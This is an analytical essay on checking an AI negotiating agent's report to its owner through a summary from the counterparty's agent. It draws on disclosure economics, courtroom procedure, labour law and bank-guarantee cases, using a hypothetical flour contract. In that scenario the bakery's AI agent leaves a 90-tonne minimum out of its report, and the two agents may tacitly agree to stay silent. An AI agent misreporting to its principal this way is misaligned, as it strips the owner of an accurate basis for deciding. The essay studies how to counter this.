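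In practice, people are often not sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game where senders held information and receivers had to guess it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers didn't infer from silence that the information was unfavourable unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more. The bakery's owner may sign one flour contract a year and never learn what the mill left out, and so has little chance to improve. The mill's agent could be writing hundreds of summaries and might soon work out what readers overlook.

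### Whether opposed advocates do better

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1997) models an arbitrator who can either investigate a dispute personally or let the parties make their cases. In the model, the second approach is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Shin's explanation is that each gain in a party's information improves the decision more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

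The comparison somewhat favours the contest because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica point out, the two advocates bring two independent pieces of evidence and the investigator has one. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) used a different model, in which an adversarial judge compares the most favourable evidence from each side and a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. They found that neither system is always better. For the bakery, the larger difficulty is that Shin's parties want opposite decisions, while the mill and the bakery's agent may both want the deal signed.

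The mill's summary could make the bakery's agent more careful, because the agent would know that someone else was about to describe the same deal. Kartik and colleagues found that this depends on whether hiding or revealing evidence is costly. If neither is, each party reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone. If hiding evidence is costly, each reveals more when the other does. If revealing it is costly, each reveals less when the other reveals more, and adding a second party can leave the decision maker worse off. That can happen even when the two parties have opposite interests, so Kartik and colleagues see their result as a qualification of Shin's.

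Whether a party discloses its evidence depends on what it expects to happen if it stays silent. A party that hides evidence expects the other party's evidence to move the reader, on average, towards what the hider believes is true. If hiding carries a penalty, a party that is undecided about whether to speak benefits from silence because the reader thinks better of its case than it deserves. A well-informed second party would tend to correct that impression, which makes hiding less attractive. If speaking is costly, the undecided party has a better case than its silence suggests, so it can save the cost of speaking and hope that the other party's evidence will help it.

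This is another reason to penalise omissions on both sides. If the bakery's agent and the mill were both penalised for what they hid, each would have more reason to be candid as the other became more candid. The penalty would have to outweigh any disadvantage of disclosing, such as revealing a trade secret, because only the difference between the two matters. However, Kartik and colleagues assume that each party has its own separate evidence. That fits the mill's plans for its depot, but not the 90-tonne clause, which both agents know about. When both parties have the same evidence, one's behaviour can affect the other's even if neither disclosing nor withholding it carries a penalty or other disadvantage.

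Other research studies how to get people to look for evidence. The best-known answer is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains its reasoning and applies it to government budgets. Suppose a government can raise spending on roads, cut it or leave it alone. It can't easily reward a researcher for the quality of the evidence, so it ties the reward to the decision. If it pays a single researcher whenever the budget changes, the researcher will find an argument for raising or cutting spending and then stop, because an argument for the opposite change would cancel out the first and leave the budget where it was. If it pays the researcher when the budget stays the same, the researcher needn't search.

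Hiring two researchers solves the problem, with one paid if spending rises and the other if it falls. Say a search costs each of them $100 and turns up evidence half the time. Spending rises only if the first researcher finds something and the second doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. A reward of $400 is then just enough to make the search worthwhile.

The mill already has a reward that depends on the decision, because it earns $15,000 if the owner signs. That gives it a reason to argue for signing. To get it to argue against signing, the owner would have to offer it more than $15,000 for a refusal, which no sensible buyer would do. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory is also about motivating people to find evidence they don't have, whereas the mill's agent already has the evidence and may withhold it. If the owner wants to pay someone to oppose the deal, it makes more sense to hire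 someone who loses nothing when the deal fails.

Beniers and colleagues point out that if two advocates search at the same time, one may find evidence early and discourage the other, so the principal has to pay extra to keep both working. If they search one after the other, the principal can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. An owner could do the same after reading the agent's report, for example by offering to pay an outside reader only for finding a cost that the report missed and that changes the decision. The drawback is that decisions take longer or rest on less research.

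### How competition can reduce information

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding competition can leave people less informed. In their example, two companies each sell a drug for the same condition. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, independently of the other. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can either reveal nothing or let every patient find out whether its drug would work well for them.

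If neither company reveals anything, the cautious half of patients don't buy, and the companies split the other half, with 25% of all patients each. If only company 1 reveals, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works, and company 2 sells to the remaining patients who always buy, 40% of the total. If both reveal, they still split the half who always buy, and each gains another 9% of all patients from the cautious ones for whom at least one drug works. The table lists company 1's share of patients first, then company 2's.

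| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. So both stay silent and sell to 25%, although both would sell to 34% if they revealed everything. If they could agree on a joint policy, they would choose disclosure, and the patients would be better informed.

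The result changes if each company can also publish facts about its rival's drug. When neither company has disclosed anything, one that exposes its rival raises its own share from 25% to 40%, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. For the bakery, a second mill that lost the contract could be this kind of informant. It would gain if the owner refused to sign, so it would gladly explain what is wrong with the winner's terms. But it would have to see those terms first, and the winning mill may insist on keeping them confidential.

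Gentzkow and Kamenica use the example to find out when competition is safe. Their condition is that whenever the parties could together produce a more informative result, any one of them could produce it alone by adding to what the others have revealed. When this holds, competition never leaves the audience with less information than the parties would have revealed by agreement. If the agreed result were more informative than the competitive one, at least one party would prefer it and could bring it about alone, so the competitive result would not last.

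The condition seems to hold for the terms of the flour contract, because both agents have the text and the message log, so either can reveal any clause. It fails for facts that only one side has, such as the mill's plans for its depot or the bakery's worries about losing a supermarket. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that the two agents reveal as much as they would if they cooperated with each other. Two agents that are both trying to get the contract signed might cooperate by saying nothing about the minimum.

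The model also leaves out much of the bakery's problem. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that parties decide what to reveal before they know the answer, like a company that commits to publishing a trial before running it. But the mill's agent already knows about the minimum when it starts to write. The model also assumes that revealing information is free and that everyone speaks at the same time.

They note that speaking in turn can produce a different result, even when their condition holds and everyone has further chances to speak. A party may withhold something it would like to reveal because it expects the others to respond with facts it would rather keep hidden. The mill might want to tell the owner that the bakery's agent turned down a better offer, but fear that the agent would reply by pointing out the minimum. This can happen without any agreement between them, though a later section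 also considers agreements. The owner can reduce this risk by collecting both accounts before either agent sees the other's and by not allowing replies, but then neither agent can correct the other's mistakes.

Finally, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out anyone else's information with useless messages. Their reader takes in everything without effort, so the worst a party can do is say nothing. The bakery's owner has limited time and could miss the 90-tonne minimum if the mill's agent mentions it on page 14 of a summary that lists every conceivable cost.

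## Opposing counsel and how far the courtroom comparison holds

Courts also get most of their information from people with something to hide. In the adversarial procedure of English-speaking countries, the two sides find and present the evidence. *Adversary System*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the usual features of this procedure as a fairly passive tribunal, lawyers who present the evidence, and direct questioning and cross-examination of witnesses. In the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the judge takes an active part in gathering evidence.

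Like a trial, the counterparty summary lets you hear from the opposing side, but it lacks most of the rules that make opposing counsel useful in court.

### What makes opposing counsel useful

In a lawsuit over $50,000, whatever one side wins, the other loses, so each lawyer has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. The mill's agent has no such motive if the mill wants the owner to sign and the bakery's agent does too. Lawyers are in much the same position when they agree on a deal, which happens often. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, notes that more than 95% of convicted people in the United States plead guilty or no contest, so a full contest between prosecution and defence is the exception. Class-action settlements, which a later section covers, raise the same problem, because a judge has to approve a deal that both sets of lawyers want.

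Each side in a lawsuit can also require the other to disclose some of its evidence before the trial. The encyclopedia entry *Discovery* explains that this prevents surprises in court and helps the parties settle. The bakery usually has no right to see the mill's plans for its depot, or the emails in which managers decided how large a minimum to ask for. The minimum itself is in a contract the owner already has, but the owner may well not read it. Even lawyers defending felony cases can leave documents unread, according to a study of four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020 that National Affairs summarises. A substantial number of them never opened the evidence that prosecutors had shared with them online.

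Cross-examination lets a lawyer follow up a vague answer until the witness commits to something definite. With a written summary, only the owner can ask follow-up questions, and the owner may not know what to ask. Letting the mill's agent question the bakery's agent in front of the owner would be closer to a trial. But Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* shows, in a mathematical model, that cross-examination without proper safeguards makes a court's decisions worse. The bakery's agent would at least need a chance to reply.

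A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a lawyer who fabricates evidence can lose the right to practise. An AI agent risks neither, although its owner may be liable for what it states, as the next section explains. Courts tolerate omissions much more than lies. In *Which is better*, Thomas (2023) quotes the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein complaining that parties routinely leave material facts out of their written claims or withhold them as privileged. Adversarial procedure can tolerate this because it relies on each side to supply what the other leaves out. If the mill's agent supplied the missing minimum, however, it would be more like arguing against its own client.

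The biggest difference may be the audience. Lawyers address a trained judge with no stake in the result, and professional rules restrict how they may approach the other side's client. The mill's agent would address the bakery's owner, who knows more about bread than about contracts and may be eager to close the deal. In some ways the owner is better placed than a judge, because the owner bears the loss from any mistake and so has a strong reason to get the decision right. The owner can also ask for different terms or refuse to sign without giving a reason, whereas a judge has to decide the case on the evidence.

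### What partisan lawyers find and what they pass on

Defenders of adversarial procedure argue that lawyers who want to win look harder for evidence than lawyers who only want to help the judge. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students. The students acted as lawyers in a case about whether a man who stabbed his friend after the friend knocked him to the floor had acted in self-defence. Each student could buy facts in five rounds, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to send to the judge.

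Half the students were partisans, who each represented one of the two men and believed that a favourable verdict would raise their pay. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict didn't affect their pay. Lind and colleagues also varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

The partisans searched harder than the neutral students only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought an average of 24.5 facts against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against another partisan. Neutral students bought 19.0 and 21.5 against the same opponents. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups didn't differ significantly, presumably because a lawyer who is already winning has little reason to keep paying for facts.

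Neutral and partisan students differed much more in what they passed on. Lind and colleagues scored each student on an index where 0 means the student sent the judge the same mix of facts they had found, and values near 1 mean a strong slant. Neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15, depending on the condition. Partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, which means they told the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side.

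Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what mix of facts would reach the judge. This table shows the share of facts favouring one side, called A.

| Share among the facts found | Two neutral lawyers | A partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | A partisan for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | about 64% |

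Two opposed partisans cancelled out each other's slant when the evidence was balanced. When it wasn't, the lawyer with the weaker case searched harder, so the judge saw more balanced evidence than the lawyers had found. Lind and colleagues regard this as protection against an unlucky sample of evidence, but if the sample was accurate, the judge underestimates the stronger side. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) derive a similar bias towards the less likely account from a mathematical model, and find that the bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court gets better at weighing it. Opposed partisans also didn't give the judge reliably more facts than other pairs did. Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average.

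None of these pairs quite matches the flour deal. If the bakery's agent reports candidly and the mill's agent is partisan, the middle column is the closest, and the deal will look somewhat better to the owner than it is. If both agents mainly push for a signature, they are two partisans for the same side. Lind and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but each partisan in their study held back nearly everything unfavourable, so a second one on the same side would probably add very little.

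The proposal tries to avoid this by telling the mill's agent to write only about costs. The neutral students did report fairly when told to, but their pay also didn't depend on the verdict. Because the experiment changed the instructions and the pay together, we can't tell which made the students candid. The mill's agent would also be told to be candid, but the mill would lose money when it was.

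Taking a side can also distort an advocate's own view of the case. In an experiment reported in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2019), law students argued a randomly assigned side in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions leaned towards that side, and reminding them that prediction calls for neutrality didn't help. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that the role skews how legal professionals interpret evidence as well as what they believe. AI models may not react to a role as students do. Still, as a simple precaution, the mill could give the contract and the message log to a fresh copy of the model and have it write the summary. That copy would still be working for the mill, but it wouldn't have spent the negotiation arguing the mill's case.

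### Who knows the hidden fact

The law students had to search for their facts, whereas the mill's agent already knows about the minimum. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) that is closer to this situation. A referee decided between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who held a fact that would discredit his own case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came out, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses with an interest in the result.

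The inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when Mr. Right had no idea what Mr. Wrong was hiding. If he had a clue about the hidden fact, the adversarial version did better on both measures, probably because a party with a clue knows what to press the opponent about and wants to win enough to do it.

When the deal is bad for the bakery, the mill is in Mr. Wrong's position. The bakery's agent negotiated the clause, so it has much more than a clue, which would normally favour adversaries. But Mr. Right wanted to expose the fact, and the bakery's agent has left it out of its report. The owner is therefore closer to a referee whose Mr. Right has no clue, and would probably do better by asking questions than by waiting for the two agents to volunteer information. That is even clearer for facts only the mill knows, such as its plans for the depot.

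Questions about outcomes work better here than questions about clauses, because the owner doesn't need to know which clauses exist. The owner could ask the mill's agent, "What would I owe in a year when I ordered no flour?" The correct answer is $99,360, which reveals the minimum even to someone who has never heard of minimum purchases. The question also makes it harder for the agent to stay silent about the minimum, because it has to give the figure, refuse, or state a false figure that the owner can check against the contract. A company could send the same few questions with every deal, including how much it would cost to leave early and what could raise the price.

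Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used part of the same data to study cases in which the hidden fact never came out. Shin's theory predicts that adversarial decisions will be more accurate when one party is better informed, but Guerra and colleagues report that the study found the opposite. Adversarial referees were also more likely to split the disputed amount equally. An owner who hears two conflicting accounts may also be tempted to split the difference. But if the mill's agent reports a minimum and the bakery's agent denies it, the owner has no reason to assume that the truth lies in between, because the contract shows whether there is a minimum.

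### The effect of a second voice

A second account might help even if it contained no new facts. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested whether people rely less on an initial bias when two people present the facts of a case, as in an adversarial system, than when one person does, as in an inquisitorial system. Guerra and colleagues report that initial bias affected decisions less with two presenters. An owner who has just read a cheerful report from the bakery's agent may have a similar bias, and a separate account of the costs could weaken it. The experiment gives no reason to expect this if both accounts recommend the deal.

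The order of the accounts may matter too, though it's hard to predict how. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) explains that an opening statement can give listeners a story, and they then tend to accept facts that fit it and play down or explain away the rest. This suggests the bakery's agent gains an advantage if the owner reads its report first. In contrast, *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) uses a mathematical model in which witnesses can't lie and both sides can call the same ones, and finds that a party may gain from going second and never from going first. Those assumptions fit two agents reading the same contract fairly well, but the model also assumes a judge who reasons perfectly and isn't swayed by a good story. A company with many contracts could vary the order and see whether its decisions change.

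### The case for each kind of procedure

In adversarial procedure, the people who know most about the dispute and have the most to lose search for the evidence. A neutral investigator has less reason to keep looking after forming a firm opinion. Lind and colleagues suggest that this is why their neutral students bought fewer facts than partisans with weak cases. If the investigator's facts are unrepresentative, the judge gets the same distorted picture, and nobody has a motive to correct it.

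Loyalty is a separate argument for the adversarial approach. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) contrasts the American defence lawyer with the "revolutionary lawyer" described by law professors at the University of Havana, whose first job was to determine whether the client was guilty and, if so, to seek the most suitable punishment. A defendant with such a lawyer has nobody on their side, and the bakery's owner is in a milder version of that position if both agents are mainly trying to get the deal signed. This supports giving the owner a loyal agent, but a summary from the mill can't supply that loyalty.

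Critics of adversarial procedure reply that lawyers try to win whether or not their side is right. Findley describes American lawyers coaching witnesses and suppressing facts, and cites an experiment in which witnesses' testimony shifted toward the side whose simulated lawyer had interviewed them. Findley mainly objects that a contest reveals the truth only when the opponents are roughly equal, and that most defendants are much weaker than the state. One study of New York City found that court-appointed defence lawyers had investigated only 27% of their homicide cases and 12% of their other felony cases. By late 2011, DNA tests alone had cleared more than 270 people convicted of serious crimes in the United States.

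AI negotiators can be just as unequal. If the mill has a much stronger model than the bakery, the bakery's agent may miss a harmful clause that the mill's agent drafted carefully. The bakery's owner could then learn about the clause only from the summary by the mill's agent, even though the mill benefits from the clause.

Contests can also be wasteful. In the model that Guerra and colleagues built, each side spends money to win damages of *D*, and the judge's own inquiry gives the side that is in the right a head start worth *H*. The two sides together spend *D* − *H* on average, and the side in the right wins with probability

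½ × (1 + (*H*/*D*)²)

Without a head start, each side is equally likely to win, and the two sides spend as much as they are fighting over. If *H* is half of *D*, they spend half as much and the side in the right wins 62.5% of the time. In laboratory experiments, a more inquisitorial setting did reduce spending, and defendants who had been careful won more often, but fewer cases settled out of court. An owner who looks up a disputed point in the contract gives the accurate account the same kind of head start.

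The model assumes that the judge's inquiry always helps the side that is right, but real inquiries often don't. Findley cites wrongful convictions in Switzerland that happened partly because prosecutors failed in their duty to investigate impartially. Many scholars therefore favour a mixture of the two systems. Slobogin, in *Lessons From Inquisitorialism*, would keep the American trial but give judges more control over it and take expert witnesses out of the contest between the two sides. Findley would have lawyers alternate between prosecution and defence, with both sides guiding a shared investigation before they argue the case. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025), who discuss Italy's move towards a semi-adversarial civil procedure, don't consider either system superior.

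Thibaut and Walker, who led the early experiments, eventually argued that the right procedure depends on the kind of dispute. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) restates and revises their theory. Thibaut and Walker recommended leaving the parties in control of the evidence when their interests conflict and they want a fair division, but giving control to a neutral decision maker when the aim is to find out what is true. The haggling over the price of flour was a conflict of interests, so the two agents could reasonably argue it out between themselves. Whether the contract obliges the bakery to pay for 90 tonnes is a question of fact. The owner isn't neutral but has good reason to want the truth, so the owner should run the inquiry and treat both agents as witnesses.

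## How the law treats a counterparty that explains a deal

An owner who questions the mill's agent bypasses their own agent and deals with the other side directly. Lawyers, unions and husbands have long acted as go-betweens, reporting on deals that someone else has to approve. Some laws bar the other side from explaining the deal to that person, and others require it to explain. All of these laws grew out of dealings between people and companies, so applying them to AI agents takes some guesswork.

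### Why a lawyer may not talk to the other side's client

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which nearly all US states have adopted in some form. Under Rule 4.2, a lawyer may not discuss a matter with someone whom another lawyer represents in it, unless that lawyer consents or a law or court order allows the conversation. If the bakery and the mill both had human lawyers, the mill's lawyer couldn't write to the bakery's owner about the 90-tonne minimum without permission from the bakery's lawyer. The owner can't waive the rule, so the mill's lawyer has to end the call even if the owner rings up to ask about the contract.

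So the lawyer whose account the owner wants to check can block the check. The ABA's official comment gives three reasons for the rule: an opposing lawyer may take advantage of a layperson, damage the client's relationship with their own lawyer, or get the client to reveal something a lawyer would have kept private.

An owner can read the counterparty's summary without replying, so reading it reveals little private information. Follow-up questions are riskier. An owner who asks what happens in a year with no orders hints that they fear one, which is another reason to send the same standard questions with every deal.

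The other two dangers remain. The mill's agent could use the summary to pressure the owner or to turn the owner against an agent that bargains well. If the bakery's agent had spent months holding out for a lower price, the mill could call this reckless and suggest that a more reasonable agent would have saved the owner money. An owner who can't follow the negotiation might believe it.

The rules put duties on the client's own lawyer rather than letting the other side's lawyer check. The client decides whether to settle. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it says, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to decide.

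Lawyers don't always tell their clients what the other side has offered. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), a prosecutor had sent Galin Frye's lawyer two written offers on a charge of driving with a revoked licence. One would have reduced the charge, with a recommended sentence of 90 days in jail. The lawyer never told Frye, and the offers expired. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and got three years in prison. The US Supreme Court held that the lawyer had breached a constitutional duty to pass on the offers. It also suggested that prosecutors make offers in writing and that courts put them on the record before a plea or trial. The defendant would then learn of the offer in court, with the judge and defence lawyer present.

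Under a 1992 ABA ethics opinion, a lawyer who suspects that the other side's lawyer hasn't passed on an offer may not ask the other client about it. The lawyer may, however, tell their own client that the two clients are free to talk to each other. Rule 4.2 restricts only lawyers, so the mill itself can write to the bakery's owner.

An AI agent run by the mill's sales department is presumably in the same position as the mill. If the bakery has only an AI agent, the owner has no relationship with a lawyer for the rule to protect. The rule is more likely to matter if the mill's legal department runs the agent and the bakery has a lawyer. Lawyers are not allowed to get around the rule by having someone else make contact for them, and a court could well treat software the same way. The companies could avoid the problem by having the bakery's lawyer consent before the talks begin.

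### Employers who go over the union's head

A union is a negotiating agent for many workers, often thousands, who usually vote on the result. Under US labour law, a union chosen by a majority of the workers in a group is the only body that may bargain for any of them. An employer that bypasses the union and negotiates with the workers themselves commits an unfair labour practice called direct dealing. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, checks whether the employer communicated directly with the workers, whether it did so to set or change their terms of employment or to undercut the union, and whether it left the union out.

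Employers may still tell workers what they have offered and why, and argue that the union is wrong to refuse it, as long as they don't threaten anyone or promise benefits in return for support.

*NLRB v. General Electric* (1969) held that General Electric went too far in its dealings with a union. After a strike in 1946, the company developed a method later called Boulwarism, after its vice president Lemuel Boulware. It studied what its workers wanted, decided what it thought was right, and gave the union a complete offer that it would change only in response to new facts. Meanwhile, it promoted the offer to the workers in a huge publicity campaign. When it used the method in 1960, the electrical workers' union went on strike for about three weeks and then gave in.

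The Board found that General Electric hadn't bargained in good faith, and a federal appeals court in New York agreed. The judges objected to the way the company had combined firm offers with publicity, though they forbade neither. The company had committed itself so firmly in what it told its workers that it could no longer change its position, which left the union with little to negotiate.

The counterparty summary avoids this problem as long as the mill's agent writes it after the bargaining is over. A message sent after talks fail, which an earlier section suggested adding, is riskier. If the mill knows it can appeal to the owner, it may bargain less seriously, let the talks fail and then present the owner with a final offer. The owner would then lose most of the benefit of a tough agent. To prevent this, the owner could accept only messages about offers the mill had already made to the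 bakery's agent.

### The Canada Post vote

Canadian federal law gives employers a formal way to bypass the union and put an offer directly to workers. Under section 108.1 of the Canada Labour Code, the responsible minister can order a vote on the employer's latest offer if that is in the public interest. Canada Post (2025) asked for such a vote on 30 May 2025, two days after making what it called its final offers to the Canadian Union of Postal Workers. The two sides had been negotiating for more than 18 months and had been through a national strike. The minister approved the request on 12 June (Hartwig, 2025, *Canadian Union of Postal Workers rejects offers from Canada Post*). More than 53,000 workers could vote from 21 July to 1 August, on separate offers for an urban unit and a rural and suburban unit.

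In the weeks before the vote, Canada Post explained the offers to its workers. It posted the full texts online with fact sheets and videos, and its *Understanding the offer* (2025) announced a summary mailed to every worker's home. The union urged its members to vote no and set up its own fact-checking site. National Post's *What the final offer from Canada Post includes* (2025) lists the union's objections. The table shows them beside claims from Canada Post's question-and-answer page, *Let's be clear* (2025), and from the company's news releases and fact sheets.

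| Subject | What Canada Post told workers | What the union told workers |
|---|---|---|
| First-year pay | It rises by 6% | The real increase is 1% |
| Part-time jobs | A cap limits the new weekday jobs to 15% of full-time letter carrier assignments, and some current part-timers get a higher minimum of hours | Full-timers lose overtime, and the hours of current part-timers suffer |
| Routes planned afresh each day | At most 10 facilities will try them, and carriers keep a consistent delivery area | Managers can squeeze in as many deliveries as possible |
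| Moving work between carriers | Supervisors do it only before carriers leave the depot in the morning | Managers gain power to favour some workers over others |

The two sides' figures for pay are both correct, though they look incompatible. In its release about the vote, Canada Post (2025) advertised 6% in the first year and 13.59% over four years. Workers had already received 5 of those 6 points in December 2024, which the release omits but Canada Post's fact sheet for the urban unit, *Understanding the offer*, includes. Compared with what workers were already earning, pay would have risen by just under 1% in the first year (1.06/1.05) and by 8.2% by the fourth. A worker who saw only the headline figure could have expected a much larger rise than the offer contained.

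The questions and answers fit the earlier prediction that a counterparty will correct mistakes that make a deal look worse than it is. Canada Post denied that current part-timers would get fewer hours, that carriers would have to bid for a new route every day and that the pension would change. It corrected only beliefs that made the offers look bad. It also left out some of what workers would lose. The company wanted to abolish the five minutes that urban workers get to wash their hands before meals, which the union called a health and safety problem. Neither the questions and answers nor the May release in which Canada Post (2025) set out the offers mentions this.

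Some of the corrections were still useful. For the rule on moving work between carriers, Canada Post cited the page of the urban offer that contained its commitment, so any worker could check it. When asked whether the offers would cancel all of the union's national policy grievances, the company said they would settle only the ones listed in the offers. That denial would show a worker who had never heard of the issue that the offers would end some grievances.

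Both units rejected the offers, with 68.5% voting against in the urban unit and 69.4% in the rural and suburban one, according to Global News' *Canada Post workers rejected ‘final’ contract offers. What happens next?* (2025). Adam King, a labour scholar at the University of Manitoba, said in the article that this wasn't a "resounding" rejection, since more than 30% of voters had supported the offers against their union's advice.

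Before the vote, Canada Post told workers in *Why these are our best and final offers* (2025) that it could go no further. In its new offers that autumn, Canada Post (2025) withdrew a signing bonus of up to $1,000, citing its worsening finances. But by December the two sides had settled on contracts that Canada Post (2025) said included higher wage increases and better benefits. The first-year raise went from 6% to 6.5%, and both figures include the 5% already paid. The second- and third-year raises stayed at 3% and 2%. The contracts also ran a year longer, to January 2029.

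This time a majority of the union's national board approved the deal before the members voted, according to Canada Post's *CUPW tentative agreements* (2026). National Post's *Anonymous website advocates union members vote 'No' on tentative agreement* describes critics who called the new deal worse than the rejected one and said it kept many of the same rollbacks. The members accepted it anyway, by 89.0% and 85.9%, and Canada Post (2026) announced the signing in June 2026.

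In both rounds, then, most voters went along with their own representatives. Direct access to the employer's account didn't win over a majority in 2025, although the employer had sent it to every home. The workers also had some reason for doubt. The claim that Canada Post could go no further was one that they couldn't check, and within months the company had gone a little further. (Its circumstances may have changed, of course, and half a percentage point is not much.)

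A worker could have accepted every figure in the employer's mailing and still voted no, to defend the union or because 1% was too little, so the vote doesn't show that workers disbelieved the employer's facts. *Canadian Union of Postal Workers urges workers to reject contract offer* (Krugel, 2025) reports that union president Jan Simpson told workers a yes vote would give Canada Post "the green light to steamroll workers now and in the future". Canada Post replied that the vote was only about the offers. The effect of the employer's campaign is unknown because there is no comparison group of postal workers who voted without hearing from it.

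The workers also had an advantage that was missing in the flour deal, because their agent, the union, opposed the contract while the counterparty, Canada Post, promoted it. Economists expect full disclosure under conditions close to these. If the union had wanted the contract signed as much as Canada Post did, workers might not have heard about the five minutes for washing their hands.

### What a seller has to tell a buyer

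The mill isn't dealing with a union, and it may have no duty to tell the bakery's owner anything. In England and the United States, a business that signs a contract is normally bound by terms it didn't read, and companies bargaining with each other generally don't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side. The law of agency makes the owner's position worse, because it usually treats what an agent learns about a deal as known to the principal. A court would therefore tend to assume that the bakery knew about the minimum its agent negotiated. Courts haven't settled how far this applies to an AI agent, but a company that relies on one can't count on an exception.

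US law makes a potentially useful exception for known mistakes. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, treats a party's silence as a false statement if that party knows that the other is mistaken about what a written contract contains and that speaking up would correct the mistake. But the mill normally hasn't seen the report by the bakery's agent, so it doesn't know that the owner is mistaken. Keeping the report private hides the owner's price limit from the mill, but it also gives the mill an excuse for staying silent.

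Once the mill writes a summary, the owner may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages if a false statement in it persuades them to sign. A literally true statement can still count as false if it misleads by leaving something out. A summary that claims to list what the deal costs the bakery but omits the minimum could well count as false for this reason.

A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy, which was elsewhere on its website, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why the customer should have had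 to check one part of the website against another.

This liability helps an owner who receives a summary, but it gives the mill a reason not to provide one. Silence is usually legal, and the mill might have to defend in court anything its agent writes. The owner could make the summary a condition of signing, so the mill can't simply decline. English judges tried something similar with banks.

### Banks that had to warn a wife

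In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband wanted his wife to let the bank use their home as security for his company's debts. He told her that the security was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. The documents contained no such limit, and the bank was about to let the company borrow up to £135,000. The bank's staff didn't explain this to Mrs O'Brien, and she signed without reading the papers. When the bank tried to take the house, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, sided with her.

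Mrs O'Brien was in much the same position as the bakery's owner. She relied on an account from someone who wanted the deal to go ahead, while the other side knew the true terms and also wanted her signature. The Lords expected the bank to explain the deal itself in future cases. A representative should meet the wife without her husband, tell her how much she could owe, warn her of the risk and urge her to take independent legal advice. If the husband had misled or pressured her and the bank hadn't taken reasonable steps like these, she could have the guarantee set aside.

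That gave banks a strong incentive to inform guarantors. A bank tries to enforce a guarantee when the borrower can't pay, which is when it most needs the house, and a wife about to lose her home will look hard for anything the bank failed to explain. The flour minimum creates the opposite incentive, because the mill collects in a bad year.

Even so, the banks didn't hold the meetings. Lord Nicholls gave their reasons in the leading opinion in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), where the House of Lords heard eight later disputes together. The banks thought they would lose more than they gained by meeting the wife, and they didn't want the responsibility of advising her. Customers whose loans went bad had also claimed that a branch manager once promised to keep supporting the business. Such claims led to long court cases, and some turned out to be true. Ho (2002), in *Undue Influence*,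 likewise attributes the banks' reluctance to a fear of being accused of misrepresenting the loan or of giving assurances about how they would enforce it.

A written summary or log would avoid part of that problem, because it would make the disputes the banks feared, about what somebody had said in a private conversation, less likely. But a bank that puts its explanation in writing is still responsible for it, and the mill would face the same objection.

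Lord Nicholls thought that the bank was the party best equipped to inform the wife, but found its reasons for avoiding the meeting understandable. The Lords therefore accepted an alternative. The bank may rely on written confirmation from a solicitor acting for the wife that she has received proper advice. It still has to do several things itself:

- It must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants the confirmation and ask her to choose a solicitor. It must also tell her that, once she has signed, she should not be able to dispute that the documents bind her.
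- It must give the solicitor the financial facts. These ordinarily include what the new loan is for, how much the husband already owes, the size of his overdraft and the terms of the new loan.
- If it believes or suspects that the husband has misled or pressured his wife, it must tell her solicitor why.

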